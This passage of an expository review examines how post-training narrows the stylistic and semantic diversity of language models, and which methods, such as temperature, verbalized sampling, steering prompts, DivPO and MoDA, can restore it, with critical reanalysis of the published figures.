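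Summaries don't fit this conclusion as well as the paper's text suggests. When the final Think model summarised forum posts without reasoning, its semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. On the two sets of news articles, it rose from about 0.09 to 0.22 and 0.17. But the summaries also became much worse. On the forum posts, the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference in 12.5% of cases, down from 38%. Much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries, and the study doesn't separate good summaries from bad ones as it does correct and incorrect programs.

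The format includes the chat template as well as the reasoning section, and Yun and colleagues found that the template narrowed both the form and the content of answers. If it has the same effect on Olmo 3, some of the drop in diversity between the base model and SFT could come from the prompt rather than the training. Post-training can leave most of the diversity intact, as it did in RL-Zero, but RL-Zero's accuracy on GSM8K was 50% to 61%, far below Think's.

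Karouzos and colleagues show that content narrows in the same stages that strengthen the style in other studies. They didn't count headers, bullet points or stock phrases, so their results don't show that the models with the most exaggerated style produce the least varied ideas. A researcher could check this by counting stylistic features in the study's answers and comparing the counts with the semantic diversity of the answers to each prompt.

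### Rewarding spread during training

Mahapatra measured both stylistic ratios and diversity in the same small models. The aim was to reduce the exaggerated style by training models to keep their next-token probabilities spread out. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, the average surprise at the actual next token. Mahapatra subtracted a multiple of the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \lambda H$$

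A larger $\lambda$ rewards the model more for being uncertain. Mahapatra trained four copies of Pythia-410M from scratch on part of the Pile, each with a different $\lambda$, and gave them the same 15 expository prompts as the larger models.

| $\lambda$ | Mean amplification ratio | Distance from 1 | Distinct-4 | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.232 | 48.4 |
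| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.225 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.220 | 239.3 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.267 | 786.5 |

In this experiment, models with a mean ratio closer to 1 are not consistently more diverse, though they should be if an exaggerated style and a loss of variety were the same thing. Distinct-4, the share of four-token sequences that are different, rises at every step, while the ratio's distance from 1 falls, rises and falls again. The rank correlation between them is zero, but four models are far too few to establish that style and variety are unrelated.

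The measures of diversity also rank the models differently. Of the four models, the one with $\lambda = 5$ has the highest distinct-4, which indicates the most variety, but also the highest self-BLEU, which indicates the most overlap between outputs. The model with $\lambda = 1$ has the lowest self-BLEU, although its mean ratio is furthest from 1.

Mahapatra considers $\lambda = 5$ the best setting because it combines a mean fairly close to 1 with high lexical diversity. However, perplexity rises from 48 to 787, which is a serious problem. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average surprise on human text it hasn't seen, and corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Mahapatra attributes the increase to greater diversity, not worse text, and argues that perplexity no longer tracks quality.

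The training objective suggests a less favourable explanation. Take a single context in which token $i$ really comes next with probability $p_i$, and let $q_i$ be the model's probability for it. If $H$ is the entropy over the whole vocabulary, the best possible model for this objective satisfies

$$p_i = \lambda\, q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{c}$$

where $c$ is a positive number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A token that never occurs in this context has $p_i = 0$, so its probability in the model is $c$ instead of zero. The value of $c$ is tiny, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

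For example, assume a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context where only one continuation is possible, such as the last letters of a half-finished word. The best model would then behave as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the only correct token | The same after sampling at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 11% | 85% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 39% |

With $\lambda = 5$, the ideal model would pick a wrong token more often than the right one, even at the lower temperature that Mahapatra used. A trained model may not reach this optimum, but the very high perplexity is consistent with it coming close. In that case, much of the increase in distinct-4 could be noise. Human readers would have to judge whether the text at this setting reads well, and Mahapatra leaves such tests to later work.

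### What a mean near 1 conceals

The mean ratio of 0.78 at $\lambda = 5$ suggests that the model uses the 24 features about three quarters as often as people do. The ratios for individual features are very different:

| Feature | Ratio at $\lambda = 0$ | Ratio at $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Landscape" | 18.97 | 3.43 |
| "Robust" | 3.48 | 4.64 |
| Numbered lists | 1.72 | 3.21 |
| "However" at the start of a sentence | 0.02 | 0.87 |
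| Bullet points | 0.003 | 0.64 |
| Semicolons | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Headers | 0 | 0.06 |
| Ten others, including parentheses and ellipses | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the features appeared in neither model's output. At $\lambda = 5$, none of the 24 ratios falls within the 10% tolerance that Mahapatra applied to the released models. The mean is close to 1 only because the high ratios for "robust", "landscape" and numbered lists offset the low ones.

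An average of the distances is harder to fool than a distance from the average, because over-use and under-use can't cancel. If $r_f$ is the ratio for feature $f$, this measure is

$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_f |r_f - 1|$$

It is 1.68 for the model without the entropy reward and 1.05 for the model with $\lambda = 5$. Practically all of this apparent improvement comes from "landscape". Over the other 23 features, the value is 0.97 without the reward and 0.99 with it. A model that never used any of the features would score exactly 1.

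The published means don't match the published ratios. The 24 feature ratios average 1.09 for $\lambda = 0$ and 0.64 for $\lambda = 5$, not 0.63 and 0.78. With the recalculated means, the model without the entropy reward is closer to 1, which would reverse the 40.5% improvement that Mahapatra reports. However, the error could be in the individual ratios rather than the means.

Mahapatra also compares the small model with commercial ones and finds it 96.7% to 98.2% closer to its corpus. But the released Pythia-410M, which had no entropy reward, had a mean ratio of 1.13 in the main study. That is 0.13 from 1, closer than the specially trained model, which was 0.22 away. The small model's advantage over commercial models therefore probably comes more from Pythia than from the new objective.

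### Over-use that accompanies a loss

In at least one setting, some features become more frequent while a model loses others. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, trained five small models repeatedly on their own output, from generation 0, the released model, to generation 10. In each round, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them, with no human text mixed in. This repeated self-training can lead to model collapse, and it differs from the single course of post-training that an assistant receives.

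Liu followed 17 features and ranked them by how much grammatical structure they need. A word like "however" can go into almost any sentence and has depth 0. A question or a passive has depth 2, because it changes the structure of a clause. The changes for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, were:

| Feature | Depth | Change from generation 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers ("however", "moreover") | 0 | +126% |
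| Hedges ("perhaps", "possibly") | 0 | +44% |
| Em dashes | 0 | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Semicolons | 1 | −64% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Parentheses | 2 | −57% |
| Passive voice | 2 | −56% |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | +2% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

The rise in connecting words and the fall in semicolons resemble parts of the chatbot style. But these changes are relative to the model's own earlier output rather than human text, so they aren't amplification ratios in the usual sense.

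General measures of variety did not show the loss. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total, rose by 9.8% in windows of 100 words. This rise may be partly due to the sampling program, which penalised tokens already used in the text. Words became longer, and parsed sentence structures became 45% deeper. Liu argues that the sentences chained more phrases together rather than nesting them in more complex ways. As with the Olmo stories, vocabulary widened while another kind of variety was lost, in this case variety in the kinds of sentence. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on its own output fell from 41 to 13, which means it gave the text it wrote a much higher probability.

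A control experiment supports the link with self-training. When GPT-2 went through the same rounds of training on fresh human text, the features hardly changed, and their depth had no relation to the small changes that occurred (rank correlation 0.04). With self-training, the correlation between depth and the rate of decline was 0.37 for GPT-2 and 0.50 to 0.71 for the other four models. Liu also tested the usual explanation of model collapse, that rare material disappears first. Across all five models, a feature's depth predicted its decline better (correlation 0.54) than its frequency did (0.23).

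The most striking figures are less certain than the general pattern. The correlation with depth was statistically significant in every model except GPT-2 (p = 0.14). In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, question marks became 44% more common and parentheses more than eight times as common, probably because the model drifted into the style of an internet forum. All 32 prompts were openings of statements, which discouraged questions from the start and may have pulled the texts towards an essay style. The pooled correlation does not depend on question marks and exclamation marks, since excluding them strengthened it slightly, to 0.57.

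The rise in connecting words also depends on the sampling method. When Liu let GPT-2 sample from its full distribution at temperature 1, features of depth 0 fell by about 11% on average over five generations, and features of depth 2 fell by 26.5%. Nearly all the features also declined when sampling was much narrower than in the original setup. Structure can therefore be lost without any over-use of surface markers, so over-use is an unreliable sign of that loss even in the one setting where the two can appear together.

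Liu reports how often each feature occurs but not how much its use varies between texts. An invented example with the same percentage changes shows why the falls are more informative than the rises. Suppose 25% of a model's texts contain a question and 20% contain a word like "however". After a 92% fall, 2% contain a question. After a 126% rise, 45% contain "however". If a share $p$ of texts has a feature, the variance of its presence is $p(1-p)$:

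| Feature | Share of texts, before and after | Variance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 25%, 2% | 0.19, 0.02 |
| "However" | 20%, 45% | 0.16, 0.25 |

The texts have become much more alike in whether they ask a question, and less alike in whether they use "however". When a feature almost disappears, the outputs become more uniform in that respect because nearly all of them lack it, but a feature that becomes more common makes them more uniform only once most of them have it. This is another reason to treat the near-absence of semicolons as better evidence of narrowing than the abundance of headers, though neither measures how varied the ideas are.

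## Whether the missing variety can be brought back

Most measurements of narrowing describe a model's default, because researchers compared the answers it gave to a plain prompt. A narrow default doesn't show that the model can no longer give other answers. An assistant that usually suggests meat dishes may still write a good vegan recipe when asked. A model's reachable range is the set of answers that some reasonable prompt can still get from it.

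Entropy can express the difference. Suppose a researcher picks an instruction $X$ at random from a list and the model replies with $Y$. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the variety among replies to the same instruction, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the reply depends on the instruction. Take eight instructions that each ask for a different viewpoint. A model that has one fixed reply for each of them shows no variety when someone repeats an instruction, but it has eight effective replies overall. A model that ignores the instructions has only one.

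If resampling, instructions or examples restore human-like variety, the model can still produce that range. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different prompt might have worked. The recovered answers also have to be good. When the variety comes from the instructions, someone has to think of them, so a user who doesn't know about an alternative won't see it.

### Raising the temperature

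Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it helps little when the probabilities are sharply peaked. For example, the most likely next token might have a probability of 99%, while nine good alternatives have 0.1% each and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%.

| Temperature | Favourite | Nine good alternatives together | Unsuitable tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
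| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 95.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 68.4% | 6.2% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 3.4% | 84.7% |

The combined probability of the good alternatives is at most about 6.4% at any temperature. The risk of an unsuitable token also builds up over a reply, because the program applies the temperature at every token. If all 300 tokens of a reply had these odds, 74% of replies would contain no unsuitable token at temperature 1, but only 0.4% would at 1.2.

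A filter that removed exactly the unsuitable tokens would give the alternatives 22% of the probability at temperature 2. Real filters are less precise. For example, at temperature 1.2, top-p sampling with a cut-off of 0.95 would leave only the favourite.

Changing the temperature still affects a model's output after post-training, but often makes it worse. *Generative AI mode collapse* exaggerates when it calls temperature useless because the distribution is the same at every setting. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent random people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Raising the temperature sharply reduced the quality of the answers.

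If post-training had only sharpened the base model's distribution, as the theory of typicality bias predicts for equally useful replies, sampling at a higher temperature could exactly reverse the sharpening. In the example of three phrasings, a temperature of 5 would restore the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But the temperature would have to apply to whole replies, and sampling programs apply it to one token at a time.

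### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues change the prompt instead of the sampling settings. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers at once and a probability for each. The user typically requests five responses drawn at random from the full distribution, or only from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10.

They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to each prompt, and that the typical reply depends on what the prompt asks for. If someone asks for a joke about coffee, the typical reply is one particular joke. In their example, five separate requests all produced the same pun about a mugging. If someone asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the typical reply is a set of different jokes, which should resemble the distribution that the base model learned.

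In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human evaluators' scores rose by 25.7%. Zhang and colleagues report that the method did not reduce factual accuracy or safety, and that more capable models benefited more. Quality fell when they asked for too many answers in one call, so they split large requests into several calls.

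The method doesn't change the weights, and the prompt doesn't suggest any jokes or plots, so whatever variety it recovers must have survived post-training. This is good evidence that much of the narrowing in creative writing affects only the model's default output. The missing third is harder to interpret, because some of a base model's diversity comes from text that nobody would want to recover.

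The stated probabilities are weaker evidence. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for the name of a US state, 95% of the answers were California and 4.8% were Texas, an effective number of 1.2 states. With verbalized sampling, Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities for the 50 states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large training corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12). But a model can learn that people write about California more often than Wyoming, as it learns other facts, without being able to draw states at those rates.

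It is also unclear whether the probabilities are necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers to a question. The table shows how much of the set of possible answers each prompt covered when the models could give up to 50 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
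| Ask for all answers, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Request in the system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| Request in the system prompt, with probabilities (the original method) | 79.2% | 68.6% |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, though only slightly in two of them, and hurt in the other. Most of the benefit in this test came from asking for many answers at once, although listing answers to a simple question is different from writing stories.

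### When instructions stop working

Verbalized sampling relies on the model's ability to follow an unusual instruction, and post-training can damage that ability too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish default collapse from a loss of in-context steerability. Default collapse means that a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In-context steerability is the model's ability to express a different perspective when explicitly prompted to.

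They trained models on CDEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of the six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, giving twelve runs per model and method. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

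GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 went through SFT. GPT-4.1 mini also went through DPO, and Llama 3.1 through RLHF. At each saved checkpoint, Dierking and colleagues ran three tests:

- Default: the model answers a neutral prompt.
- Steering: the prompt describes one perspective and tells the model to answer accordingly. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instructions for both perspectives.
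- Recognition: the model identifies which answer expresses a given perspective.

Under SFT, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and fell as training continued. By the end, steerability and recognition were both near zero in Llama 3.1, which nearly always gave the trained answer whatever the prompt said. RLHF and DPO also reduced steerability, and the reduction was larger when the penalty for departing from the base model was weaker.

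The models lost steerability more slowly in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it, so multiple-choice tests alone would overstate the loss. With more training, the free-form answers also became harder to steer.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models couldn't identify the opposing answer or could identify it but failed to give it. Most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition had also failed. They then trained the final Llama checkpoints on recognition questions for both perspectives. After a few updates, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default stayed largely the same.

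This is an intermediate kind of loss. The steering prompts could no longer elicit the opposing view, but very little training restored it, so the relevant knowledge had probably survived in the weights. The recognition and steering prompts were worded alike, so some of the recovery could also come from practice on a similar task.

The training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that it represents released assistants, whose post-training combines many goals. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested released models, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model a few examples from a source, such as one person's answers to a survey, and measured how well it predicted the next example. The examples were meant to override the model's prior expectations.

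When models had to adopt an unfamiliar pattern of answers from examples in the prompt, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, also with examples in the prompt, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The instruction-tuned models could therefore still use examples to work out a task, but were worse at using them to adopt an unfamiliar pattern of answers.

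Much of the damage was overconfidence. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the base version of Gemma was right 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%. But the average surprisal of the real answer rose from 1.50 to 4.10 nats, so its typical probability fell from 22% to under 2%. The instruction-tuned model gave far less probability to answers other than its top choice. Adjusting the temperature might correct some of this overconfidence, so the falls in accuracy are better evidence of lost steerability than the rise in surprisal.

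Sorensen and colleagues also trained the base models with another method, called Spectrum Tuning. Each training example contains a description and many outputs from the same source in random order, and the model learns only to predict the outputs. On new tasks, these models were about as steerable as the base models. Their multiple-choice accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. Further training therefore doesn't have to reduce steerability, though Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model rather than repairing a finished assistant.

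### Poems that keep rhyming

Rhyme, for example, looks like a minor habit when measured by its amplification ratio, but it is hard to change. *Cultural Collapse* (Heuser, 2025) cites a study by Walsh, Preus and Gronski in which about 90% of model-written poems rhymed, compared with 65% of human ones. The ratio is only 1.4, but it would be only 1.54 if every model-written poem rhymed.

Heuser generated 15,018 poems with nine models and counted a poem as rhyming if it had at least four rhyming lines in every ten. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 95% of the models' poems rhymed. Between 84% and 91% of human poems from before the late nineteenth century rhymed, but only 4% of those by postwar poets. The models' rate was therefore about 1.1 times that of the older verse and 24 times that of the postwar verse.

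When Heuser asked for unrhymed poems, 53% still rhymed on average. The rates were 88% for Gemini Pro, 83% for OLMo 2, 50% for the Claude models, 36% for ChatGPT, 31% for DeepSeek and 25% for Llama 3.1. The models may have misunderstood some of the prompts. Some asked for blank verse, which is unrhymed by definition, and every model except ChatGPT tended to answer those with rhyme. Errors by the rhyme detector are an unlikely explanation, because it found so little rhyme in postwar poetry.

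In another test, the models had to finish a human poem from its first five lines. For postwar poems, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 rhymed about 60% of the time and its base version about 10%, so the base model could evidently write unrhymed verse when the opening called for it. The instruction-tuned version could too, since it rhymed only 25% of the time when told not to rhyme. An explicit instruction seems to have reduced its rhyming more than an example did, though the two tests used different prompts.

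All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 long ago. Newer models may follow the instruction better. Different companies' models already differed so much that the 53% average is a poor guide to any current model.

### Training for diversity

Lanchantin and colleagues' Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes which answers a model learns from. Ordinary DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO draws a pool of answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and sets a high and a low threshold. The preferred answer is the most unusual of those above the high threshold, and the rejected answer is the most common of those below the low one. The rest of the training is the same as in DPO.

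For the invented people, Lanchantin and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs and measured the share of names, cities and occupations that were distinct. The share was 54.14% for DivPO, more than six times the 8.54% for DPO. They report this as "45.6%" more diverse, which is the difference in percentage points. The quality score was 0.141 for DivPO and 0.139 for DPO. But both models had trained on this one prompt, so the result doesn't show that DivPO restores variety in general.

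The reported 74.6% increase in diversity over DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality, is for lists of five keywords that could go into a story, not for stories themselves. When Lanchantin and colleagues had Llama turn the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the number of different words was only 15% higher than with DPO, and the quality score was 2.3% lower. A setting that favoured diversity more strongly gave 30% more different words but lowered the quality score by 6.7%. The quality scores came from the same reward model that selected the training pairs, so they don't show whether people would notice the drop.

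A model trained with DivPO gives varied answers all the time, even when the user wants only the best one. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method called MoDA that makes diversity optional. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with a system prompt that assigns it a different numbered role each time, from "You are role 1" to role 6. Leaving out the weights of the different terms, the reward for answer $i$ is

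$$r_i = q_i + g_i \min_{j \ne i} d_{ij} - c_i$$

where $q_i$ rewards quality, $d_{ij}$ is the embedding distance between answers $i$ and $j$, and $c_i$ penalises tricks such as excessive length or switching language. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the answer is good enough compared with the original model's answers to that prompt, and 0 otherwise. A bad answer therefore earns nothing for being unusual. Using the distance to the nearest answer means that one strange reply can't earn a diversity reward for five similar ones. After training, a prompt without a role gets an ordinary answer.

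The results for Qwen3-8B include clear gains and some costs:

| Measure | Reasoning off: before, after | Reasoning on: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding distance | 0.164, 0.419 | 0.174, 0.695 |
| Diversity according to a classifier | 0.427, 0.482 | 0.438, 0.552 |
| Mean accuracy on seven tests | 62.9%, 73.2% | 75.8%, 76.8% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 84.5%, 86.7% | 90.3%, 83.9% |
| Quality on NoveltyBench (open-ended prompts) | 4.58, 5.47 | 4.90, 3.39 |

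The embedding distance probably overstates the method's gain in diversity, because training rewarded that kind of distance directly. The increases were much smaller when measured with the classifier, which checks whether answers imply each other. The gains also depend on the task. When the model proposed a future scientific paper with reasoning off, the embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

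In one example, the extra variety came with some answers that fitted the question less well. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. With MoDA, the six roles produced six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night", and one was a Michael Connelly crime novel that is not usually found in such lists.

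Numbered roles alone were not enough, since the trained model's embedding distance was 77% higher than the original model's with the same role prompts. MoDA adds no outside text, so its diversity is limited by what the original model could already write. Its success therefore suggests that the variety was still in the weights but that simple role prompts couldn't bring it out. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the question set of the same name, also trains models to produce diversity on demand. It reports that this preserves variety during later reinforcement learning on maths and code, where a collapsed model would keep trying the same solution.

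Dierking and colleagues let the developer decide how often each perspective should appear. If reward training alone would give perspective $s$ the share $p(s)$ and the developer's target is $q(s)$, the best compromise is

$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which matches it exactly. If reward training would lead to a 99% to 1% split and the target is even, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives about 91% to 9%. Within each perspective, the probabilities of the replies relative to one another stay as reward training left them. The method has so far had only a preliminary test, with one 8-billion-parameter model in two settings.

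### Which losses a prompt can undo

One way to compare these cases is by how much a prompt has to change the odds. In Heuser's results, asking for unrhymed verse lowered the average odds of rhyme from the default 19:1 to about 1.1:1, a factor of 17. Matching postwar poets would take a factor of about 450. A strong enough instruction can restore an answer that post-training made a hundred times less likely, but the same instruction will fail if post-training made the answer a million times less likely.

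Layout is the easiest to restore. In *The Last Fingerprint*, a plain request for prose removed nearly all headings and lists. Asking for several answers recovers much of the variety in jokes and stories, but suppressing a model's visible reasoning mostly did not. Verse form is harder to restore, at least in the models that Heuser tested. In the one-sided experiments, prompts eventually stopped working, and only further training restored the missing views. How easily a prompt removes headings and bullet points is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can still express a view that its training disfavoured.
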